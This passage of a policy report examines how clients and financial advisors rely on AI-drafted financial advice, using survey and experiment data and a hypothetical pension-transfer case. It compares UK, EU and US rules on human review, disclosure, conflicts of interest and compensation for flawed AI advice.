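In research by CFP Board, which certifies American financial planners, more than half of investors felt comfortable acting on AI advice without checking it (cited in Cornick, 2026, *AI Competency May Be the Next Fiduciary Requirement*). In the Evergreen.ai study that Almazora described, a smaller share, 29% of people who had asked AI about their finances, reported having acted on an answer without verifying it.

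In the April survey, Yonder asked UK consumers who had used AI to choose a financial product what they did next. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they compared the AI's advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion. But a comparison can miss an error. Helen could check both pensions' charges and still lose her guarantee.

Evergreen.ai's most surprising finding, published in October 2026, was about people who already had an advisor. The company analysed responses from 1,981 American adults.

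| | Had an advisor | Had no advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Asked AI about their money in the past year | 63.8% | 38.5% |
| Of those, acted on an answer without checking it | 41.9% | 14.4% |

Multiplying the two rows shows that about 27% of people with an advisor had acted on an unchecked answer, compared with fewer than 6% of people without one. The researchers suggest that people used to professional guidance may treat a chatbot as one more advisor, but they caution that the data show only an association. Evergreen.ai also has a commercial interest, because its app competes with general-purpose chatbots.

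People with advisors may ask more questions. Suppose everyone acts on 5% of the answers they receive without checking them. Someone who asks three questions in a year then has a 14% chance of acting on at least one unchecked answer, while someone who asks eleven has a 43% chance. These figures are very close to Evergreen.ai's, even though everyone in the example is equally careful.

Some evidence supports this explanation. *Clients are already using AI to research finances* (Karlson, 2026) reports a Betterment survey of 1,001 American investors with advisors, in which the most engaged clients used AI the most. They tended to ask basic questions, such as how much to keep in an emergency fund. Acting on an unchecked answer to that question is much less risky than relying on one to transfer a pension. Betterment sells services to advisors, so it has a reason to present clients' use of AI as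 harmless.

Another possibility is that clients check less because they expect their advisor to catch mistakes. The advisor can do so only if they hear about the chatbot's answer in time. In a survey of 200 American financial professionals by the annuity provider Security Benefit, which Almazora also reported, 45% said clients often or sometimes bring information from AI into discussions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask people how many questions they had asked AI, what their latest unchecked answer was about, how much money depended on it and whether they had told their advisor.

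### What clients know about their own advisor's AI

Many clients have apparently never discussed AI with their advisor. In March 2026, the asset manager Janus Henderson surveyed 1,000 Americans with at least $250,000 to invest. Only 33% said their advisor had discussed how they use AI (Janus Henderson, 2026), and nearly half disagreed that their advisor had done so (Rizzuto, 2026). Yet 79% said they would be upset if their advisor used AI without disclosing it (Janus Henderson, 2026).

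Some of those advisors may not have used AI, so the survey doesn't directly measure undisclosed use. Security Benefit's survey, in which 85% of professionals used AI, allows a rough estimate. If the same share of these clients had an advisor who used AI, at least 52% of them had an advisor who used it but hadn't discussed it with them.

Advisor360°'s *2026 Connected Wealth Report* (2026) covers 300 American advisors surveyed in September and October 2025. Only 21% brought up AI with clients unprompted, 49% discussed it only when clients asked, and 30% didn't discuss it at all. Helen is unlikely to ask about AI if nothing in her report suggests that AI drafted it.

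Advisors may keep quiet partly because they fear that clients will pay less. Morningstar's *Advisors Are Using AI Everywhere. Is It Actually Creating Value?* reports that investors expect a lower price when an advisor has help from AI. Janus Henderson concluded that there was no evidence of this, but its results are less clear. On average, people who read about a financial planner who used AI were willing to pay 0.85% of their assets a year, compared with 0.95% for people who read about a similar planner with no mention of AI. With 250 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The gap would cost an advisor £180 a year on Helen's £180,000. But for an investment manager, it was only 0.02 percentage points.

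None of these surveys covered what clients think their advisor checks. The closest result in Janus Henderson's survey is that 85% agreed their advisor is ultimately responsible for AI-generated advice and materials. These clients may still not know whether anyone has compared the advice with their original papers.

Clients seem to value human review highly. 401(k) Specialist's *More Advisors Expect AI to Outpace Traditional Practices* cites a survey of retirement savers by the investment company Invesco, in which 25% fully trusted AI to select investments for them, and 58% would do so if a human reviewed its choices. The savers could have imagined this review as anything from a quick read to a complete reworking of the case. The German bankers' review increased customers' trust without reducing the number of bad recommendations.

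A better survey would compare each client's answers with their advisor's. Researchers could ask Helen whether she thinks her advisor opened the old policy papers, looked up the charges and compared other pensions, then ask the advisor which of these steps they took. The difference would show how much of her trust depends on checks the advisor didn't make.

### What advisors say about using and checking AI

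In Advisor360°'s survey, 93% of advisors wanted control over final decisions and advice when using AI. InvestmentNews' *Advisors warm to AI, but still have trust issues* adds that just 3% trusted AI-generated financial recommendations. But an advisor who wants the final say can still approve a draft after a quick skim. The survey didn't measure how long advisors spent on each draft, how often they changed one or how many flaws they caught.

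Most advisors would also let AI do some tasks without review. Only 8% would allow this for rebalancing portfolios and making trades, but 28% would allow it for updating client records. Advisor360°, which sells software to advisors, describes such administrative tasks as low-risk and easy to reverse. That underestimates the risk, because later advice depends on client records. If a tool left the guarantee out of Helen's record, her advisor could carefully compare the draft with the record and still miss the omission.

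Few American advisors seem to use AI to choose investments. In Security Benefit's survey, 49% used it for taking notes or transcribing meetings, 47% for summarising research and 12% for building client portfolios. UK advisors may be further ahead. In the Fidelity Adviser Solutions survey, 40% said their firms were using or implementing AI for suitability work, though some of the firms implementing it may not have started using it.

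It is also unclear what advisors do with the time they save. Fidelity Adviser Solutions found that 71% of advisors expected AI to help them spend more time on client-facing work over the next three years. Morningstar found no evidence that advisors who used AI more were spending significantly more time with clients. It suggested that they might be using the time to expand their business, or might not be saving much. Morningstar also accurately counts human review as one of AI's costs, but this gives firms a reason to cut that review.

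In a 2025 survey by the trade publication Financial Planning, 65% of respondents saw a significant or moderate risk to their organisation from advisors using AI to guide investment decisions. Professional Adviser's *Advisers concerned clients are being misled by AI* (2026) reports that 68% of UK advisors were concerned about clients being misled after turning to AI without professional guidance. That concern is reasonable, but advisors would also lose business if clients were happy to rely on chatbots.

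### When people's answers don't match their behaviour

People generally say they prefer human advice, and some experiments have found the same preference. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans had at least some confidence in financial advisors' expertise, while no more than 30% had the same confidence in AI. Janus Henderson showed people identical advice to put more of their portfolio into shares, telling half that it came from an AI tool and half that it came from a financial professional. On a scale from 1 to 7, their comfort with acting on it averaged 3.8 for the AI and 5.1 for the professional. This matches how customers behaved at the German savings bank.

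The preference for humans was weaker when the news was bad. Janus Henderson also asked people how they expected the American stock market to perform, then showed them a forecast of a 20% rise or a 20% fall. People shown the rise increased their expectations by 5.8 percentage points if the forecast came from professionals and by 3.3 if it came from AI. People shown the fall lowered their expectations by about 7.5 points in both cases. People may therefore respond more strongly to bad news from an AI than to good news from one.

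In the experiment with two funds, by contrast, investors followed chatbots more readily than ordinary participants did. Surveys can't measure the effect of a chatbot's arguments, which may persuade even clients who say they distrust AI.

Worrying about conflicts of interest doesn't seem to protect consumers much either. In the FCA's April survey, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend products or actions that benefit companies rather than them. But in the fund experiment, investors who knew about the bank's bonus resisted bad advice about as often as those who didn't.

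Survey and experimental results also differ on how confident people are in their own judgment. In Janus Henderson's survey, 70% said that a lack of confidence in judging whether AI advice is reliable was a barrier to using it for financial decisions. In the FCA's experiment on credit applications, most people felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, although many missed the algorithm's worst errors. The two studies had different participants, but those in the experiment had also just read an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Some people may be less realistic about their ability after reading an explanation.

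Acting on AI advice isn't necessarily a mistake, however. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied the trades of American investors whose wealth management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She compared portfolio changes among investors who had begun using it with those among investors who had not yet started. Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points.

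As a result, investors could expect to lose an average of 0.43 percentage points less return a year to poor diversification, or about £770 on savings the size of Helen's. Investors with the least diversified portfolios gained more than twice as much. Investors chose when to start using the assistant, so some may already have been planning to diversify. The study measured diversification, so it would not have detected a loss like that of Helen's guarantee.

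## What the rules require of advisors and tell consumers

Regulators in the UK, the EU and the US all hold financial firms responsible for their advice, even if software wrote it. The regulators' rules depend on predictions about how people behave. Requiring an advisor to approve every AI draft protects Helen only if advisors catch flaws, and requiring her advisor's firm to disclose a conflict of interest protects her only if clients read the disclosure and act on it. The experiments and surveys can test these predictions, although few of the researchers set out to do so.

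### The UK: clear responsibility but little detail about review

If Helen's advisor signs a transfer that ignores her guarantee, the advisor's firm is accountable and cannot blame the tool's supplier. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they get from third parties, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

The FCA's suitability rules require the firm to send Helen a report explaining why the recommendation suits her and its possible disadvantages. Losing a guaranteed income is a disadvantage, so a report that omits it does not meet this requirement. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes offering fair value and communicating in a way that helps customers make informed decisions.

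The Senior Managers Regime also holds individuals accountable. A firm must name the person responsible for each key area of its business, and the FCA can penalise anyone who fails to take "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach in their area. Mills sees this as a check on firms that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing quickly.

None of these rules specifies how long an advisor must spend on an AI draft or which papers the advisor must open. Mills defines a human in the loop as someone who must review or approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. An advisor can meet that definition by skimming Helen's report for two minutes and signing it, which is why Mills thinks it isn't enough to say that a person is in the loop. Mills wants firms to define the reviewer's tasks, information and powers to intervene, and to be clear about how they record a reviewer's challenges and how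 a reviewer escalates a problem.

For Helen's transfer, the advisor's task might be to compare the draft with her original policy papers instead of the tool's summary. The tool would flag the 1993 letter as unreadable, and the advisor could hold the transfer until the pension provider confirmed whether there was a guarantee. The firm would keep a record of the query. These steps would help, but advisors with excellent instructions could still miss half the flaws. The steps also aren't compulsory. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of how firms test, govern and assign responsibility for AI, but EconoTimes reports that they add no new requirements.

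A senior manager could show that they took reasonable steps by planting flaws in drafts, measuring the share that advisors catch, and changing the training or workload if that share is low. But a client who complains might use a low figure against the manager. Firms may prefer not to measure it unless the FCA makes clear that it will treat an honest low figure more favourably than no figure.

No FCA rule specifically requires Helen's advisor to tell her that AI drafted the report. Data protection law requires the firm to explain how it uses her personal data, but firms usually do this in a privacy notice, which she may never read. In November 2026 the FCA set out its expectations for AI that takes actions itself in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that the FCA warned firms they must communicate transparently.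 These expectations less obviously apply to a tool that only drafts reports for an advisor.

An older law may protect Helen better than any guidance on AI. Under the Pension Schemes Act 2015, if her pension is worth more than £30,000, her provider must check that she has taken advice from an authorised advisor before it lets her swap this kind of guarantee for a more flexible pension. Related regulations require the provider to send her a written warning about what she would give up, so she could learn about the guarantee even if her advisor and the tool both missed it. The provider knows which of its pensions have guarantees, so nobody has to find the 1993 letter. However, it checks only that she took advice, not whether the advice was good.

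### The EU: a rule on automation bias that leaves out investment advice

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, also requires advice to be suitable. Under its detailed rules, using an automated or semi-automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. The firm must give a retail client a statement of how the advice fits their goals and circumstances. If the advisor recommends switching investments, the firm must also compare the costs and benefits of the switch. That comparison should make the advisor think about what the client would give up, unless the tool that recommended the switch also drafts the comparison from the same incomplete facts.

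The main guidance on AI in this area is *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a statement by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services* reports that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The risks ESMA listed include over-reliance on AI by both firms and clients, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA issues initial guidance for firms using AI in investment services* (2024). ESMA also expects firms to be open with clients about AI's role in investment decisions, so an EU client is somewhat more likely than Helen to hear about it.

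The EU's AI Act, unusually, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

But Article 14 covers only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly creditworthiness checks on individuals, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Investment recommendations aren't among them, so Article 14 would apply to a loan officer who reviews an AI's credit score but not to an advisor who reviews an AI-drafted portfolio.

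Lawmakers had a reason for this choice, since refusing someone credit or insurance can shut them out of an essential service. The choice is harder to defend as a judgement about where people need help with oversight, because advisors get less feedback on their mistakes than loan officers do.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can measure their effect. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough. An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues gives their doubt some support: professionals warned about a discriminatory AI followed it as closely as others followed a fair one. The powers to override and stop a system are more concrete, but a reviewer has to notice a problem before using them.

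The AI Act separately requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. This wouldn't apply to a report like Helen's, because only her advisor uses the tool.

### The US: general duties and a withdrawn proposal

American rules depend on who gives the advice. Registered investment advisors owe clients a *fiduciary duty*: they must act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. *Regulation Best Interest*, in force since 2020, requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and requires their firms to reduce some conflicts as well as disclose them. These duties apply whether an AI or a junior colleague drafts the advice.

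The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, confirmed in 2024 that its existing rules cover generative AI, including tools that firms buy from suppliers. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. Logs would be especially useful for detecting bias towards certain funds. FINRA stated that the report created no new requirements.

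AI can weaken the review of client messages that FINRA's rules require. A senior employee must generally approve a written message before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Firms can check messages to individual clients less strictly, often by sampling them afterwards. This distinction made sense when only mass mailings could mislead thousands of people at once, but an AI tool can write a different message to each of 5,000 clients and favor the same fund in all of them.

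In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required firms using technology to guide investors' behaviour to check whether it put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect. The proposal covered recommendations that reached clients through a human advisor as well as those that came directly from a chatbot.

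Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough under the SEC's proposal, because the agency doubted that investors could understand disclosures about such complex and fast-changing technology. In later experiments, telling people about a chatbot's conflict of interest barely changed their choices, which supports that doubt. But the proposal would not have addressed an honest mistake like the one in Helen's draft.

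Opponents argued that existing duties covered conflicts of interest and that the SEC had defined technology so broadly that the rule could apply to a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Schwab case supports both sides. The SEC obtained $187 million without a technology rule, but it did so seven years after the robo-advisor's launch. The proposed rule would have required the firm to look for the problem at the start.

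### The same bad tip from three sources

UK clients' chances of compensation depend heavily on who gave the advice. Suppose Helen has a second pension of £60,000 with no guarantee, invested in shares and bonds. She follows a tip to move it all into a single technology fund. A year later the technology fund has fallen by 50% and her old investments by 10%, so she has £30,000 instead of £54,000.

| Source of the tip | Standard it had to meet | Where she can complain | If the company has gone bust |
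|---|---|---|---|
| Her advisor | The advice must suit her personally | The firm, then the Financial Ombudsman Service | A compensation scheme pays up to £85,000 |
| Her bank's chatbot | Depends on whether it gave personal advice, support for a group or general information | The bank, then the ombudsman | The scheme may pay if the bank gave regulated advice |
| A general-purpose chatbot | No FCA suitability standard | The AI company or the courts, but not the ombudsman | The scheme doesn't apply |

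To win compensation from the advisor, Helen must show that the tip was unsuitable, not just that she lost money. That should be easy, because she was seven years from retirement and put her whole pension into one volatile fund. The ombudsman is free to use, and if she accepts its decision, the firm must comply.

The bank's chatbot is a harder case. If it took Helen's age and plans into account and recommended the fund to her, it gave regulated advice, which had to be suitable. It might instead have offered *targeted support*, a newer service in which a regulated firm makes a recommendation designed for people with similar characteristics. The ombudsman would then ask whether the fund was reasonable for people like Helen. If the chatbot only explained what technology funds are, her complaint would probably fail. In all three situations, she is still dealing with a regulated bank and can take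 her complaint to the ombudsman.

If the tip came from a general-purpose chatbot, she might have to sue. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, as confirming that an AI system has no legal personality. Any claim would therefore be against the company behind it. Consumer law might help her, but the Law Commission found that how well it works can depend on the context. Her £24,000 claim would also be too large for the small claims procedure, so she could have to pay some of the company's legal costs if she lost.

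This seems odd because the general-purpose chatbot may have given her the most personal advice. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them offering similarly personalised support unless they provide full advice. The regulatory perimeter is supposed to depend on the activity and not on who carries it out, so in Mills's example the FCA can regulate a bank, a technology company or "even a dentist" that carries out a regulated activity.

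The FCA nevertheless holds that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a solicitor's opinion piece, argued that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. One difficulty with treating a chatbot's recommendations as regulated advice is that the company must be giving them "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. An AI company clearly runs its chatbot as a business, but it is less clear that it is in the business of recommending pension funds. That would be easier to argue if the company received referral fees or payment for product placement.

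Helen may not know which case applies to her. Some financial firms now have apps inside ChatGPT, and Mills warns that customers may not know whether the financial firm, the AI company or someone else is responsible if something goes wrong.

Redress also comes too late to prevent harm, and only for people who discover they need it. Helen might not learn that she lost the guarantee on her main pension until she retires at 65. She could probably still complain, because the usual deadline is the later of six years after the advice and three years after she should have realised something was wrong. But many people in her position would never find out, so firms have less reason to look for flaws.

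### The dispute over the UK framework

Mills concluded that the UK's framework is sound and needs clearer interpretation rather than replacement. The review drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime. However, Mills expects the framework to come under strain as AI takes on more of the work.

| Part of the framework | AI recommends, human decides (level 3) | AI acts, human monitors (level 5) |
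|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works, but people may need to challenge the AI effectively | Firms struggle to show meaningful human control |
| Consumer Duty | Works, with some questions about suitability and fair value | Firms struggle to show good outcomes and customer understanding |
| Regulatory perimeter | Advice-like recommendations may fall outside it | It may miss the companies with the most influence over customers |

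Industry groups largely agree with Mills. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from a lobby group for financial services, asked for clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI. Some of the group's members wanted illustrative examples, while others feared that these would become prescriptive rules. Firms are more supportive of new limits on others, and most regulated firms that responded to Mills were concerned about competing with AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisors, welcomed the proposal to reconsider the perimeter partly because it would help keep a level playing field.

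Consumer groups are less satisfied and want people to have a right to an explanation when AI influences a financial decision, and clearer liability when it causes a loss. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told Mills that people had already made poor financial decisions after getting inaccurate or incomplete information from AI. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach, and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on senior managers' accountability for AI.

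UK data protection law already gives people some rights to information about a significant automated decision and to have a person reconsider it, but only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If Helen's advisor properly reviews the draft, Helen probably has no such rights, and if the advisor merely signs it, the firm will probably still claim that a person was involved. A right that covered AI-assisted advice would close this gap.

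It might help her more after a loss than before one. In the FCA's experiment on credit decisions, fuller explanations made people worse at spotting an algorithm's bad reasoning. But if she complained, a record of the facts the tool used could show that it never read the 1993 letter.

Clearer liability would matter most where several companies contributed to an error. Helen's claim is simple because her advisor's firm is answerable to her. But the firm may then struggle to recover the money from its supplier, and many firms told Mills that they have little visibility into the AI models they depend on. If a small firm bears the whole cost of a supplier's error, it has a strong reason to check drafts, but the supplier has less reason to fix the model, which the firm can't do itself.

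The two sides partly address different questions. Mills asked whether the rules make clear who is responsible and can adapt to new technology, and they mostly do for an advisor who reviews AI drafts. That doesn't show that the advisor will catch flaws in those drafts. Mills's assessment of level 3 assumes that people can challenge the AI effectively, but the review gathered views about this without measuring it.

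The law firm Freshfields (2026) expects the FCA to focus on whether firms' governance keeps pace with their use of AI. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that regulators must keep asking whether rules that don't mention any particular technology are still enough, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

Mills recommended that the FCA review the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027, and eventually consider asking the government for new powers. The FCA can recommend changes to the perimeter, but the Treasury sets it. EconoTimes reported that by October 2026 the FCA was working on six of Mills's seven recommendations. But Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said it would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for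 legislative change on AI* (2026).

For now, the FCA has asked the companies behind general-purpose chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information, without setting a deadline.

### Duties that depend on careful people

Most of these duties work only if someone reads carefully and acts on what they notice.

| Duty or proposal | What it assumes | How the assumption has fared |
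|---|---|---|
| An advisor approves each AI draft | The advisor catches most flaws | Professionals caught roughly 40% to 45% of errors in lending |
| A firm discloses a conflict of interest | Clients who know about it choose differently | Their choices barely changed |
| A firm explains how its AI reached a decision | Clients can judge the reasoning | Fuller explanations helped with wrong data but not with bad reasoning |
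| A chatbot shows a disclaimer | Users read it and take more care | Many young investors know AI can be wrong but would still rely on it alone |

A disclaimer could still be worthwhile if it corrected a specific false belief. For example, 44% of young investors think AI financial information is regulated, and "You cannot take a complaint about this answer to the Financial Ombudsman Service" would correct them. Most of them already know that AI can make mistakes, so a disclaimer that says only that would not inform them. Researchers could compare the two disclaimers by showing each to a random half of a chatbot's users and counting how many check the answer before they act.

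Other duties demand less of advisors and clients. Helen's pension provider has to warn her about the guarantee even if she doesn't ask. The SEC's withdrawn proposal would have made firms remove a tool's bias before anyone saw its recommendations. The Consumer Duty could have a similar effect if the FCA expected firms to compare results across thousands of clients, since that would reveal a bias that no advisor could see in a single draft. The FCA's October examples include testing results across groups of customers, but firms don't have to follow the examples.

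The FCA also wants firms' reports of major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. This could produce the first regular data on flaws in AI advice, but the numbers would be easy to misread. Suppose two firms each have 50 seriously flawed drafts in a year, and careful advisors at one firm catch 40 while careless advisors at the other catch 10. If each firm reports every flaw its advisors catch, the careful firm reports four times as many near misses and looks more dangerous, even though 40 of the careless firm's clients receive flawed advice that nobody has reported.
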